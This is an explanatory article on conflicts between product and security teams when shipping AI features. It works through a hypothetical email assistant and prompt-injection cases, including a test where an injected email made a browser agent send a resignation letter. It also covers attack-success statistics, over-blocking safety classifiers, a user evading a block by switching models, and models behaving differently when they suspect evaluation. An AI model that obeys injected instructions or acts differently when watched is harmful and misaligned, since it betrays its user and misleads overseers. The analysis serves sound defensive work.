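# Why security engineers and product engineers disagree about the same system: incentive conflicts in deploying AI features

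## Two teams and one launch decision

When a software company adds an artificial intelligence (AI) feature to a product, two groups of its employees usually judge the feature before customers get it. The engineers and managers on the product team build the feature and answer for its use, revenue and release date. The engineers on the security team look for ways to attack or abuse the system and propose protections. The two teams often disagree about whether the feature is ready. This disagreement is older than AI, but AI has probably made it harder to settle in time. Explaining why it was extending its rules for secure development, Microsoft (2026) wrote, without giving figures, that model updates, new tools and changes in how AI systems behave now outpace traditional review and leave less time for testing.

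### Who does what

A product manager decides which problem a feature should solve, for whom, and what will count as success. Product engineers write the code and test that it does the job. GitLab, for example, sells software development tools and publishes much of its internal handbook. Under its *AI Section Product Development Flow*, the product manager owns the problem, the success criteria and the customer relationship. An engineering manager owns the delivery date and the technical strategy, and a designer owns the user's experience. These people make most decisions on the spot. They judge the result by whether customers adopt the feature, keep using it, get something useful from it quickly and find that it behaves predictably.

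A security engineer starts from what could go wrong. GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* describes reviews that can include working out the threats to a new feature, reading its code in depth and attacking a running copy, with the later steps reserved for riskier features. But product people decide what a feature will do and when it will ship. GitLab's *Product Development Roles and Responsibilities* lists twenty activities, from setting a year's direction to presenting the roadmap to customers, and marks which of six kinds of lead drives each one. None of the six is a security lead. GitLab still takes security into account, and its AI teams fix the most severe bugs on separate deadlines, so those fixes don't have to compete with other work for engineers' time.

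In *How Security Can Better Support Software Engineering Teams*, Lenny Zeltser, a head of security who used to be a product manager, describes how the two teams respond to a plan to win more users. Product managers and engineers ask which new features would attract users, while the security team asks how those features would enlarge the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can get at a system. Zeltser thinks this difference is healthy because each team corrects the other's excesses.

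### An assistant that answers email

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads a user's inbox, searches the company's files and sends replies. The assistant is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that it can act, such as by sending a message or editing a file, as well as answer. The product team wants the assistant to handle routine correspondence for users. The team has succeeded if users let it handle their meeting requests and customer queries, and do so again the next week.

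The security team worries first about a hostile email. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the model, including an instruction to find the latest price list and send it to an outside address, for example. If the assistant obeys, it has fallen for prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material an AI system reads and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

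Something close to this has happened in a test. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a second model to find attacks on the agent. In one of these attacks, a malicious email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the product. The test shows that such an attack can work, but OpenAI did not report how often it succeeded or claim that any outsider had done the same.

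Security engineers set out worries of this kind in a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and how they could succeed. In a first draft for the email assistant, the attacker is anyone who can send an email. They want confidential files or a message sent in the user's name, and they can reach the model through the inbox. They succeed if the model mistakes their text for the user's instruction and has the tools to carry it out. The attack uses each of the assistant's selling points. Reading mail exposes the model to the attacker's text, file search gives it access to confidential files, and sending replies lets it send those files outside the company. Removing any one of these features would weaken the attack but also take away part of what users wanted.

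Threat models for AI are harder to finish than this one suggests. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modeling developed around software with known code paths and predictable outputs, and that AI systems break many of those assumptions.

### From idea to release

In simplified form, a feature moves from idea to design, building, launch review and release. GitLab's *Product Development Flow* allows these phases to overlap and lets a confident team shorten or skip some of them, but the order still helps show where security comes in.

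*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a process that Microsoft was then making mandatory for any software that handled personal data, ran in an organisation or connected to the internet. While a product team was still gathering requirements, it asked the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stayed with the project until release, and their duties included telling managers early if security work was falling behind.

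At the design stage, the product team wrote the threat model, one component at a time. Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's central security team considered this the most valuable part of the process, though they present that as experienced opinion, not measurement. Suppose, for example, that the product team decides the email assistant may draft replies but a person must press "send." Making that decision during design takes only a conversation, while making it a month before launch means rebuilding the feature and rewriting the announcement.

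GitLab's AI teams hold a thirty-minute design session before work on a planned feature begins, with a product manager, a designer and engineering present but no regular security representative. GitLab's *Security Review Framework*, a draft still in a dry run in mid-2026, would have product teams request a security review during design. Each feature would also get a risk score. Under the draft's rules, the email assistant would score 4 points for handling personal data, 4 for being open to every logged-in user, 3 for connecting to services outside the application's trust boundary and 3 for being new. The total of 14 counts as high risk. The draft can then add as many as 3 points for the size of the launch announcement, and just one would bring the assistant to 15, which counts as critical.

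The product roadmap also affects how soon the review happens. A critical-risk feature at the top of the roadmap gets first priority for review. The same feature at the bottom gets third priority, the same as a medium-risk feature that the business badly wants. So even a procedure that security staff run ranks features partly by their value to the business.

Engineers at GitLab build the feature in small pieces, behind switches that hide it from customers, and try it out themselves. It reaches customers only after the product manager confirms that it meets the quality bar and the designer signs off. A working prototype can be released as it stands only if it also passes a security review. If the security team first hears of the feature at this point, some of the problems are administrative. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, lists the questions that late security requirements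 raise: who owns the work, who has the expertise, and how much it adds to the project. It also warns against assuming that another team will handle security, an easy mistake when several teams share a product.

The security team then raises its findings at the launch review, a check before release that usually happens late in development. Microsoft called its version the Final Security Review. In 2005 the company held it two to six months before the software was complete. By 2012, Microsoft's *Phase 5* recommended starting it four to six weeks before release, and the review could last from a few days to six weeks. A long review could therefore leave no time for repairs.

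At the end of the review, the security adviser could certify the product, or certify it with agreed exceptions that the team would log and fix in the next release. If the two sides could not agree, the adviser could not approve the product, and the team had to fix what it could or take the dispute to higher management. The executives responsible for the business unit and for security then typically received a joint report on the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The 2012 rules are no longer current, but in a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview*, new features and material changes still go through a final security and privacy review before release.

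GitLab's security reviews do not block a release, and code can move forward without security approval. GitLab calls the reviews "guardrails instead of a gate". Requests are queued by priority, and GitLab expects that some features, mostly those it ranks lowest, will never get a full review. This is somewhat at odds with the AI section's rule that a prototype must pass security review before it ships, and the two handbook pages do not explain how the policies fit together. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the person responsible allows 48 hours for comments, or three days when the stakes are larger, and then ships. In the larger cases, that person also records any remaining objections.

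Either route can end in risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a named person to release with a known weakness unfixed. Without a record and a name, nobody has taken responsibility for releasing with the weakness. The person who accepts the risk is seldom a security engineer. The security specialist Dan Geer, quoted in *Dan Geer on Trade-Offs and Monoculture* (Schneier, 2007), wrote that "Security people are never in charge unless an acute embarrassment has occurred." Geer thought this was right, because security is a means to other ends and means involve trade-offs.

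### A late review from both sides

In *Security Mismatch*, a 2023 column in the magazine ACM Queue, Phil Vachon tells the story of a late security review from two points of view. In the product engineer's version, an email arrives with updates to the review. The team is already late with features for paying customers and cannot fix everything. The findings are not ranked by importance, and some look like theoretical problems the reviewer has just read about in a paper. To the engineer, the requirements seem to change whenever security gets involved. The engineer calls in the product manager, who decides to ship.

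The reviewer has a growing queue of products to review and, because of a hiring freeze, won't get any help. Nobody in the business has said how much risk the company is willing to accept.

That last detail largely explains the first half of the story. To rank findings, a reviewer needs to know which risks the company is willing to accept. Without a statement of those risks, a reviewer who leaves out a finding has in effect accepted its risk alone, so it is safer for the reviewer to report everything. The list then goes to a product manager who knows the deadline in detail but little about the flaws. For the email assistant, the list might give the hostile-email attack the same priority as a missing entry in a log file.

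Microsoft's 2012 rules addressed this with a "bug bar", a set of criteria for judging how serious a flaw is. Product teams were to apply it throughout development, because otherwise many old security bugs might be reopened during the final review. Zeltser adds that when ranking flaws, the security team should weigh how easily someone could exploit each one and how much the affected part matters to the business, as well as the severity rating from an automated scan.

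Vachon writes from experience and does not estimate how often reviews go this way. There is little research on the point. *Investigate how developers and managers view security design in software* (2023) reports misaligned views of quality and recommends that developers and managers agree on a level of security before design starts. However, it is based on interviews with two teams in one company, few of them with managers, and it compares developers with managers rather than product teams with security teams.

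### More than one kind of adversary on the payroll

At the larger AI companies, several groups share the work of thinking like an attacker. Google set up an AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find their weak points, alongside its traditional one. Help Net Security's interview *Google’s AI Red Team* (2023) says Google did this because attacking machine-learning systems takes deep knowledge of them, which the older team did not specialise in, and because few people can both break into a network and corrupt a model. Google also draws on threat-intelligence analysts, a Trust and Safety group that tests for abusive content, and researchers at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

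Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work differently. Its *Voluntary commitments* names a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team, whose research covers possible future risks, such as AI systems doing AI research on their own. A Safeguards team tests how well the models handle a range of policy topics. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, this team includes product specialists as well as people who work on policy, enforcement and threat intelligence, so people who build the system and people who defend it work together. The investigators in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* group start from misuse that has already occurred, and can ban the accounts behind it.

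These people have different skills and see different evidence, so a finding about how security engineers treat a software flaw may not hold for a Trust and Safety specialist worried about harassment, or for a researcher who studies whether a model might deceive its developers. The email assistant could worry all of them. The security engineer might worry about the hostile email, and the abuse specialist about a paying customer who uses the assistant to send thousands of fraudulent emails. A defence against prompt injection would not stop that customer, because the assistant is doing exactly what its user asks.

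### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose the product team wants to release the assistant on Monday and the security team wants to hold it back. The product team may be asking how the assistant handles the mail people ordinarily receive, while the security team asks how it handles the worst email somebody could write. Both answers can be correct, and if they are, showing each team the other's test results will not resolve the disagreement.

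They may also have different information. Perhaps the product team has never seen the assistant follow a stranger's instructions, while the security team does not know that the first release goes to fifty employees and cannot send mail outside the company. A demonstration or a better description of the launch could settle this kind of dispute in an afternoon.

The two teams may also disagree because the company rewards them for different things. According to Zeltser, product teams are driven mainly by shipping the features customers request, winning customers and meeting revenue targets, while security teams focus on reducing risk, complying with rules, responding to incidents and earning customers' trust. A product engineer and a security engineer could therefore agree on the question and on every fact but still want different launch dates, because a delay would hurt the product engineer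 and an incident would hurt the security engineer.

In practice, the three causes of disagreement often occur together, and they look alike from outside because in each case the product manager says "ship" and the security engineer says "wait". One way to tell them apart is to change one thing at a time. If the disagreement ends once both teams have watched the same attack, they had been working from different information. If it continues but fades once they agree on which emails the assistant must withstand, they had been answering different questions. If it continues after both steps but shifts when the company changes its deadlines or bonuses, incentives are the likely cause.

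## What it means to say that a feature works

The two teams can misunderstand each other when they discuss whether the email assistant "works", because the word can mean either that the assistant does well on average or that nobody can make it do something terrible. A feature can easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

### Typical use and the worst case

Under the typical-use standard, a feature works if it gives good enough results across the requests that real users make. To check this, the product team collects a sample of ordinary emails, scores the assistant's reply to each one and averages the scores. If the target is 95 good replies in 100 and the assistant gives 97, it passes. The three poor replies are a nuisance, but users can correct them.

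Under the worst-case standard, a feature works if no adversary in the threat model can get an unacceptable result out of it. The product team is estimating the average quality of the results, while the security team is looking for the minimum. Testing another 10,000 ordinary emails would make the average more precise but reveal very little about the minimum, because an email that gets the assistant to leak the price list has to be written on purpose.

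Whether a feature meets the worst-case standard depends on which results the company calls unacceptable and what it assumes the adversary can do. No assistant could pass if the threat model included an attacker who had stolen the user's unlocked laptop, but far more would pass if it left out emails from strangers. People who disagree about whether a feature is secure may therefore be assuming different threat models.

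### Use cases and misuse cases

Software teams often describe typical use of a system in use cases, each a completed sequence of actions that gives the user something of value. Sindre and Opdahl's *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* points out that this approach misses security requirements, which customers seldom state directly because their worry is about what should not happen. The paper therefore uses misuse cases, an idea the two had already proposed in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases* (2000). A misuse case describes a completed sequence of actions that causes a loss to the organisation or to someone with a stake in the system.

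For the email assistant, the two might look like this:

| | Use case | Misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A customer | A stranger who knows the user's address |
| Aim | To learn the price of one product | To get the confidential price list |
| Steps | The assistant reads the email, finds the price and replies | The assistant reads the email, finds the price list and sends it |
| What it depends on | Access to mail and files, and permission to send | The same, plus a model that treats the email's text as an instruction |
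| Result | The customer has an answer | A competitor may have the whole list |

The steps of an attack can be almost identical to those of normal use. Sindre and Opdahl note that attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, a crook can flood the system this way, and one countermeasure is to block repeated registrations.

One recommended method is to write the use cases first, because a system must have uses before anyone can misuse it, and then connect each likely threat to the functions it relies on. This gives the product team an idea of the protections each function would need, which may make a feature that takes a day to build look less attractive. The method also separates the requirement from the design. For example, "A stranger must not be able to get files through the assistant" is a requirement, and making a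 person press "send" is one way to meet it.

A misuse case describes a possible loss but not how likely it is. Sindre and Opdahl left that to a separate hazard analysis, which weighs the likelihood and size of each loss against the cost of preventing it. A company can therefore write down a misuse case and still decide, based on that analysis, to accept the risk.

Someone has to think of the misuse case. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes a student who collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. Most customers would be pleased by the convenience, but she wondered who else could drive away in a car by knowing its owner's name. Schneier argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, a habit he considers much harder to teach than technical knowledge.

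Some of his readers disagreed, commenting on the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, wrote that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people plan for an intelligent opponent who is trying to cause one. He added that accidents are often far more likely than attacks, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer. Colin Percival, in *Security is Mathematics*, replied that the mindset isn't special to security people and that universities have taught it for centuries. None of them offered evidence beyond experience. But even if anyone can learn to think this way, it may be hard to do while building something. Another commenter, who ran his own company and did both jobs, found that he couldn't do them on the same day.

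### How small risks add up

Security engineers often measure a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim in a given test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a rate of 1% from a test in which an adaptive attacker combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. One reason a rate this low still matters is that attackers can try repeatedly.

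Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. Sending 500 emails costs almost nothing. A product manager may hear that the assistant resists 99% of attacks, while a security engineer using the same 1% success rate expects a patient attacker to get in.

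Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. That is often untrue, and the formula can then overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the average of 1% comes from ten versions of the assistant, nine that never fail and one that fails on 10% of attempts. After 100 attempts, an attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak version but none of the others. Averaged over the ten, the chance of success is about 10%, not the 63% the formula gives. The formula overstates the risk whenever the chance varies from one target to another but stays fixed for each target.

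An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect. Suppose each of the first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the attacker learns enough from them to raise the chance to 5% for each of the next 80. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 98.6%. The company can also reduce *n*, for instance by blocking a sender after three suspicious emails, although an attacker with many addresses could get around that.

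The formula can be compared with published test results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one of Anthropic's 2025 models against "very strong" attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The news site VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for two later models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack the hostile email uses. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

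| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% | Schneier |

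The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because some test cases resist almost every attack while others fail easily. Repetition still helped the attacker a great deal, raising the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for 100. A company that knows only the single-attempt rate can use the formula as a rough upper estimate for an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier attempts, but measuring repeated attempts directly would be better.

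These are different tests, so the table doesn't show how much the models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark, and Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was less than half of Opus 4.8's. The best model from another developer on that benchmark was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers tests run before the model's September 2026 release, Anthropic writes that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Late in 2026, Gray Swan published independent results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the chance that an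 attacker would compromise a model across 15 different indirect attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the Claude models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Choosing a different model could therefore improve the email assistant's security more than weeks of work on its instructions.

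Changing where the model works could also change how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which often failed to resist attacks on a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Its later coverage of Opus 4.8 reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. Both rates are well above the model's 0.5% on the indirect-injection benchmark. A team can start with the rate a developer publishes, but it still has to attack its own assistant with its own tools connected.

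Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, attacks of the same strength could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of situations, at 95% confidence. A more skilled attacker might succeed more often. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

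### When the protection blocks the wrong thing

The company could add a filter to catch hostile emails before they reach the assistant's model. Suppose the company receives 1,000,000 emails, of which 100 are hostile. The filter catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Each wrong block is a false positive, a legitimate action that a protection stops by mistake.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
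|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate emails | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The security team sees that the filter cut the number of hostile emails reaching the assistant from 100 to one, while the product team sees 9,999 customers, colleagues and suppliers whose messages went unanswered, about 101 for each attack stopped. Only about 1% of the blocked emails are hostile, so anyone who checks them by hand will rarely find an attack and may soon stop checking.

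Both of the filter's error rates look good, but most of the emails it blocks are legitimate because hostile email is rare in this example. One percent of the many legitimate emails is far more than 99% of the few attacks. For half the blocked emails to be hostile, the filter could wrongly block only about one legitimate email in 10,000. Herley (2012) observes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that false positives make many promising detection methods unworkable.

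The decision to launch depends on how much harm the errors do as well as how many there are. Delaying 9,999 messages might be justified if the one hostile email that gets through could empty a bank account, but not if it could only produce a rude reply. The harm also depends on the filter's design, because a filter that asks the user to confirm an unusual request does much less damage when it is wrong than one that silently deletes the email.

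Anthropic has faced the same trade-off with its classifiers, automatic filters that check whether a user is asking for help with dangerous work. These filters target misuse by the user rather than text injected by a stranger, but the arithmetic is the same. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic warns that the filters err on the side of caution and will still block some harmless or doubtful requests. The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, and Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. If the email filter could cut its blocks by 55% and still catch the same 99 attacks, it would wrongly block about 4,445 emails instead of 9,999, but still only about 2% of the emails it blocked would be hostile.

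Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards used in production. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. A product team could count the increased help as progress while the security team counted the reduced refusals as a step back.

The harm from a false positive is easier to see from the blocked user's side. In the November 2026 blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards*, techtipsy, a senior product engineer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that he could fix with one line, but the safeguards stopped the work before it made the repair. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several business days, giving up his data-retention terms and handing over an identity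 document with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the repair.

He argues that criminals can do the same, so the safeguard delayed only the honest user. This is one angry person's account, and it doesn't show how often such blocks occur or how many attackers they stop. Someone who wants to prove and fix a flaw in their own product can send the same request as someone who wants to exploit it in another company's, and a classifier given only the request can't distinguish the two. Still, the story complicates the usual division of roles, because a safeguard kept a product engineer from doing security work.

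### Why defenders have to find so much

The email filter had a roughly known target, but defenders often have to find unknown flaws before attackers do. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses a simple calculation to show how large the attacker's advantage can be.

He imagines a large program with 1,000,000 bugs. Each one takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to show up. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the program's source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours a year. Paddy can therefore expect to find one bug in the first year:

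1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy, so he finds about 10,000 bugs. That is 1% of the total, so he has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's bug. Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures don't follow from his assumptions, and the corrected ones strengthen his point. He also writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years. On his assumptions, Brian would by then have only about a 10% chance of having found it, and Paddy would have around ten bugs, at least one of which Brian would almost certainly have missed.

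The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that the two men search independently. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, both men will tend to find those first, and Brian will do better than 1%. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, which suggests that a defender with a strong model might find most of what other people find. But published flaws may be easier to find than unpublished ones, and a model may have seen some in training. The same article says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of Mythos's confirmed bugs had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. So different searchers still find different bugs, and Anderson's argument depends on this.

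Anderson considers three ways out. The most obvious is that most bugs don't affect security. If only 1% do, Paddy has to recruit 100 helpers, or trade information with other attackers, to find one useful bug a year. This reduces his advantage only a little, because 100 people still cost far less than what Brian would need.

A more promising approach is to make one change that removes a whole class of bugs. If half the security flaws were stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, a better compiler might prevent them all. Rewording the email assistant's instructions to stop each new hostile email is like fixing one bug at a time. Removing its ability to send mail outside the company prevents every attack that relies on emailing a file to an outsider, including attacks nobody has thought of.

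Anderson's remaining option is to make the part that security depends on small enough for someone to check thoroughly. In the assistant, that part might be a short program outside the model that blocks every attachment until a person approves it. The security team could then test that program instead of every sentence a stranger might write. Anderson doubted that companies would soon build systems this way, mainly for market reasons. A more immediate drawback for the assistant is that the user has to approve each attachment, when avoiding such interruptions was one reason to build it.

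### Most possible attacks never happen

Anderson's calculations show what a determined attacker could do, but not that such an attacker will turn up. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that most internet users ignore most security advice yet come to no harm. It cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year. If attackers always found and used each person's weakest point, the figure should be far higher.

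Their answer is that an attack has to pay. They model an attacker who wants money, knows none of the victims and tries the same thing on as many people as possible. In words, the attacker's expected profit is

(chance that the bank or service doesn't stop the fraud) × (sum, over everyone attacked, of the chance that the attack works on that person × the gain if it does) − (cost of reaching them all)

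If an attack would lose money on average, a sensible attacker does something else, even though some victims would be easy. Knowing a dog's name might open an occasional bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Careful users lower the attack's average return, which also protects careless ones. Florêncio and Herley describe this as a defence that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts rather than on the weakest link.

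Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that protecting against every attack makes sense in high-assurance settings, but argues that it doesn't scale to financially motivated crime against two billion people. A product manager can fairly use this argument against a long list of theoretical attacks. The company then has to judge which attacks somebody could carry out at a profit, which it can at least estimate.

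The argument has limits, several of which Florêncio and Herley state themselves. Their model leaves out attackers who know their victim or act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame. It also leaves out advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue a chosen target for a long time. The model covers consumers rather than businesses, but the email assistant works inside a company that holds a confidential price list. A competitor may want that list very much and have no interest in other inboxes.

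Automation could also make some attacks profitable by lowering their cost. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. For $2,800, a spammer can reach 350 million people. For the same money, an attacker who spends one hour at the minimum wage on each target can reach only 386. Suppose such a personal attack works 1% of the time and brings in $200 when it does. The expected return is $2 per target against a cost of $7.25, so the attacker loses an average of $5.25 per target. If an AI agent could research each target and write the email for 10 cents, the same attack, with the same success rate, would make an average profit of $1.90 per target, and $2,800 would pay for 28,000 attempts. The success rate, the gain and the 10 cents are invented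 for illustration.

Attackers also have a false-positive problem, which Herley describes in his study of scammers. They waste time on people who never pay. When profitable victims are rare, only a small share of them are worth pursuing. A language model that could sort through replies cheaply would reduce the time attackers lose to false positives, and might make more victims worth pursuing.

A widely used AI assistant could weaken the sum-of-efforts defence in another way. Florêncio and Herley stress that a security habit's prevalence matters at least as much as its weakness. Millions of people choose different passwords and make different mistakes, so an attacker who has found one person's weakness still has to find the next person's. If they all use the same assistant, a malicious email that works against it in one inbox may work in many others. Their individual caution would then do less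 to lower the attacker's return.

A study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas of criminals using AI to write code has found little change in the cybercrime business so far, according to netwars' *The Sutton effect*, a column on a conference about the economics of security. The column also describes self-hosted "dark LLMs", language models tuned for scams and deepfakes that cost as little as $30 a month. Machines can already search for weaknesses in AI systems, as OpenAI's tests of its browser agent showed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes another model that the company trained for this work because its existing methods of attacking its own models couldn't keep up. Criminals may not have anything as good. But the cybercrime study's early result is about writing software, and an attack on the email assistant may need only a well-written email.

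## When a weakness counts as a flaw, an accepted risk or expected behaviour

Suppose the security team emails the assistant from an outside address, and the assistant replies with the confidential price list. The security and product teams have both watched it happen, but they may disagree about whether to call it a flaw, an accepted risk or expected behaviour. Who has to act next depends on which label they choose.

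If the company calls the weakness a flaw, it has to fix the weakness. If it calls the weakness an accepted risk, the weakness can stay, but a named person has to record the decision and answer for it. If it calls the weakness expected behaviour, it only has to document what the assistant does, and users decide whether to rely on the assistant.

| Label | What the company must do | Who answers for later harm | Example for the email assistant |
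|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Fix it | The company, until the repair works | Stop the assistant from sending files outside the company |
| Accepted risk | Record it and name an owner | The named owner | A director signs for a trial with fifty employees |
| Expected behaviour | Document it | Mostly the user | A help page warns that the assistant may act on text in emails |

Companies use the terms "flaw", "accepted risk" and "expected behaviour" loosely, and more than one can apply to the same attack. Most ordinary bugs are easy to label. If an assistant sent every reply twice, for example, a programmer could correct the mistake without taking away anything users want. Prompt injection is harder to label because nobody has a complete fix, and the partial fixes remove things users want.

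### Why the model can't just ignore the email

When a user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model then predicts what follows, one token at a time. The tokens it produces can form a reply or a request to a tool, such as a file search.

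Nothing in this process enforces a boundary between commands and material to read. A developer can put markers around the emails and train the model to give less weight to anything inside them. This helps, but the model has only learned a tendency to discount the marked text, and a cleverly worded email can overcome it.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that these models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source. A customer might write, "Please send the invoice to our Leeds office instead." A good assistant acts on this instruction, even though it comes from an outsider and appears in material the assistant was asked to read. An assistant that ignored every such instruction would be much safer, but it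 couldn't handle customer queries.

Security engineers have met a similar problem before in SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into a website form and a badly written program passes it to the database as a command. The repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sets the command's structure first and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then can't read that text as a command, and the visitor notices no difference. Unlike ordinary language, SQL has a grammar that lets software separate code from data, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why the repair works.

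David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (8 December 2025) that security staff with experience of websites often assume the two problems have similar solutions. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

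He therefore advises designers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. They should limit those tools with ordinary software rules and log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to get an attack right. Security teams and the people who own the risk need to know that some of it will remain. If the system can't tolerate that remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. This is blog guidance and doesn't bind vendors, but it treats prompt injection as a risk that somebody has to own.

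Two weeks later, OpenAI described a security update to its Atlas browser agent and wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering (tricking people into doing something against their interests), is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It was more optimistic than David C about reducing the risk over time by finding new attacks and retraining the model against them. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its confirmation requests carefully, and give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever the inbox requires.

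OpenAI's announcement therefore partly fits all three labels. The company defended against the attacks it had found, acknowledged that others would remain, and told users how to protect themselves. Outsiders can't tell how large the remaining risk is. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

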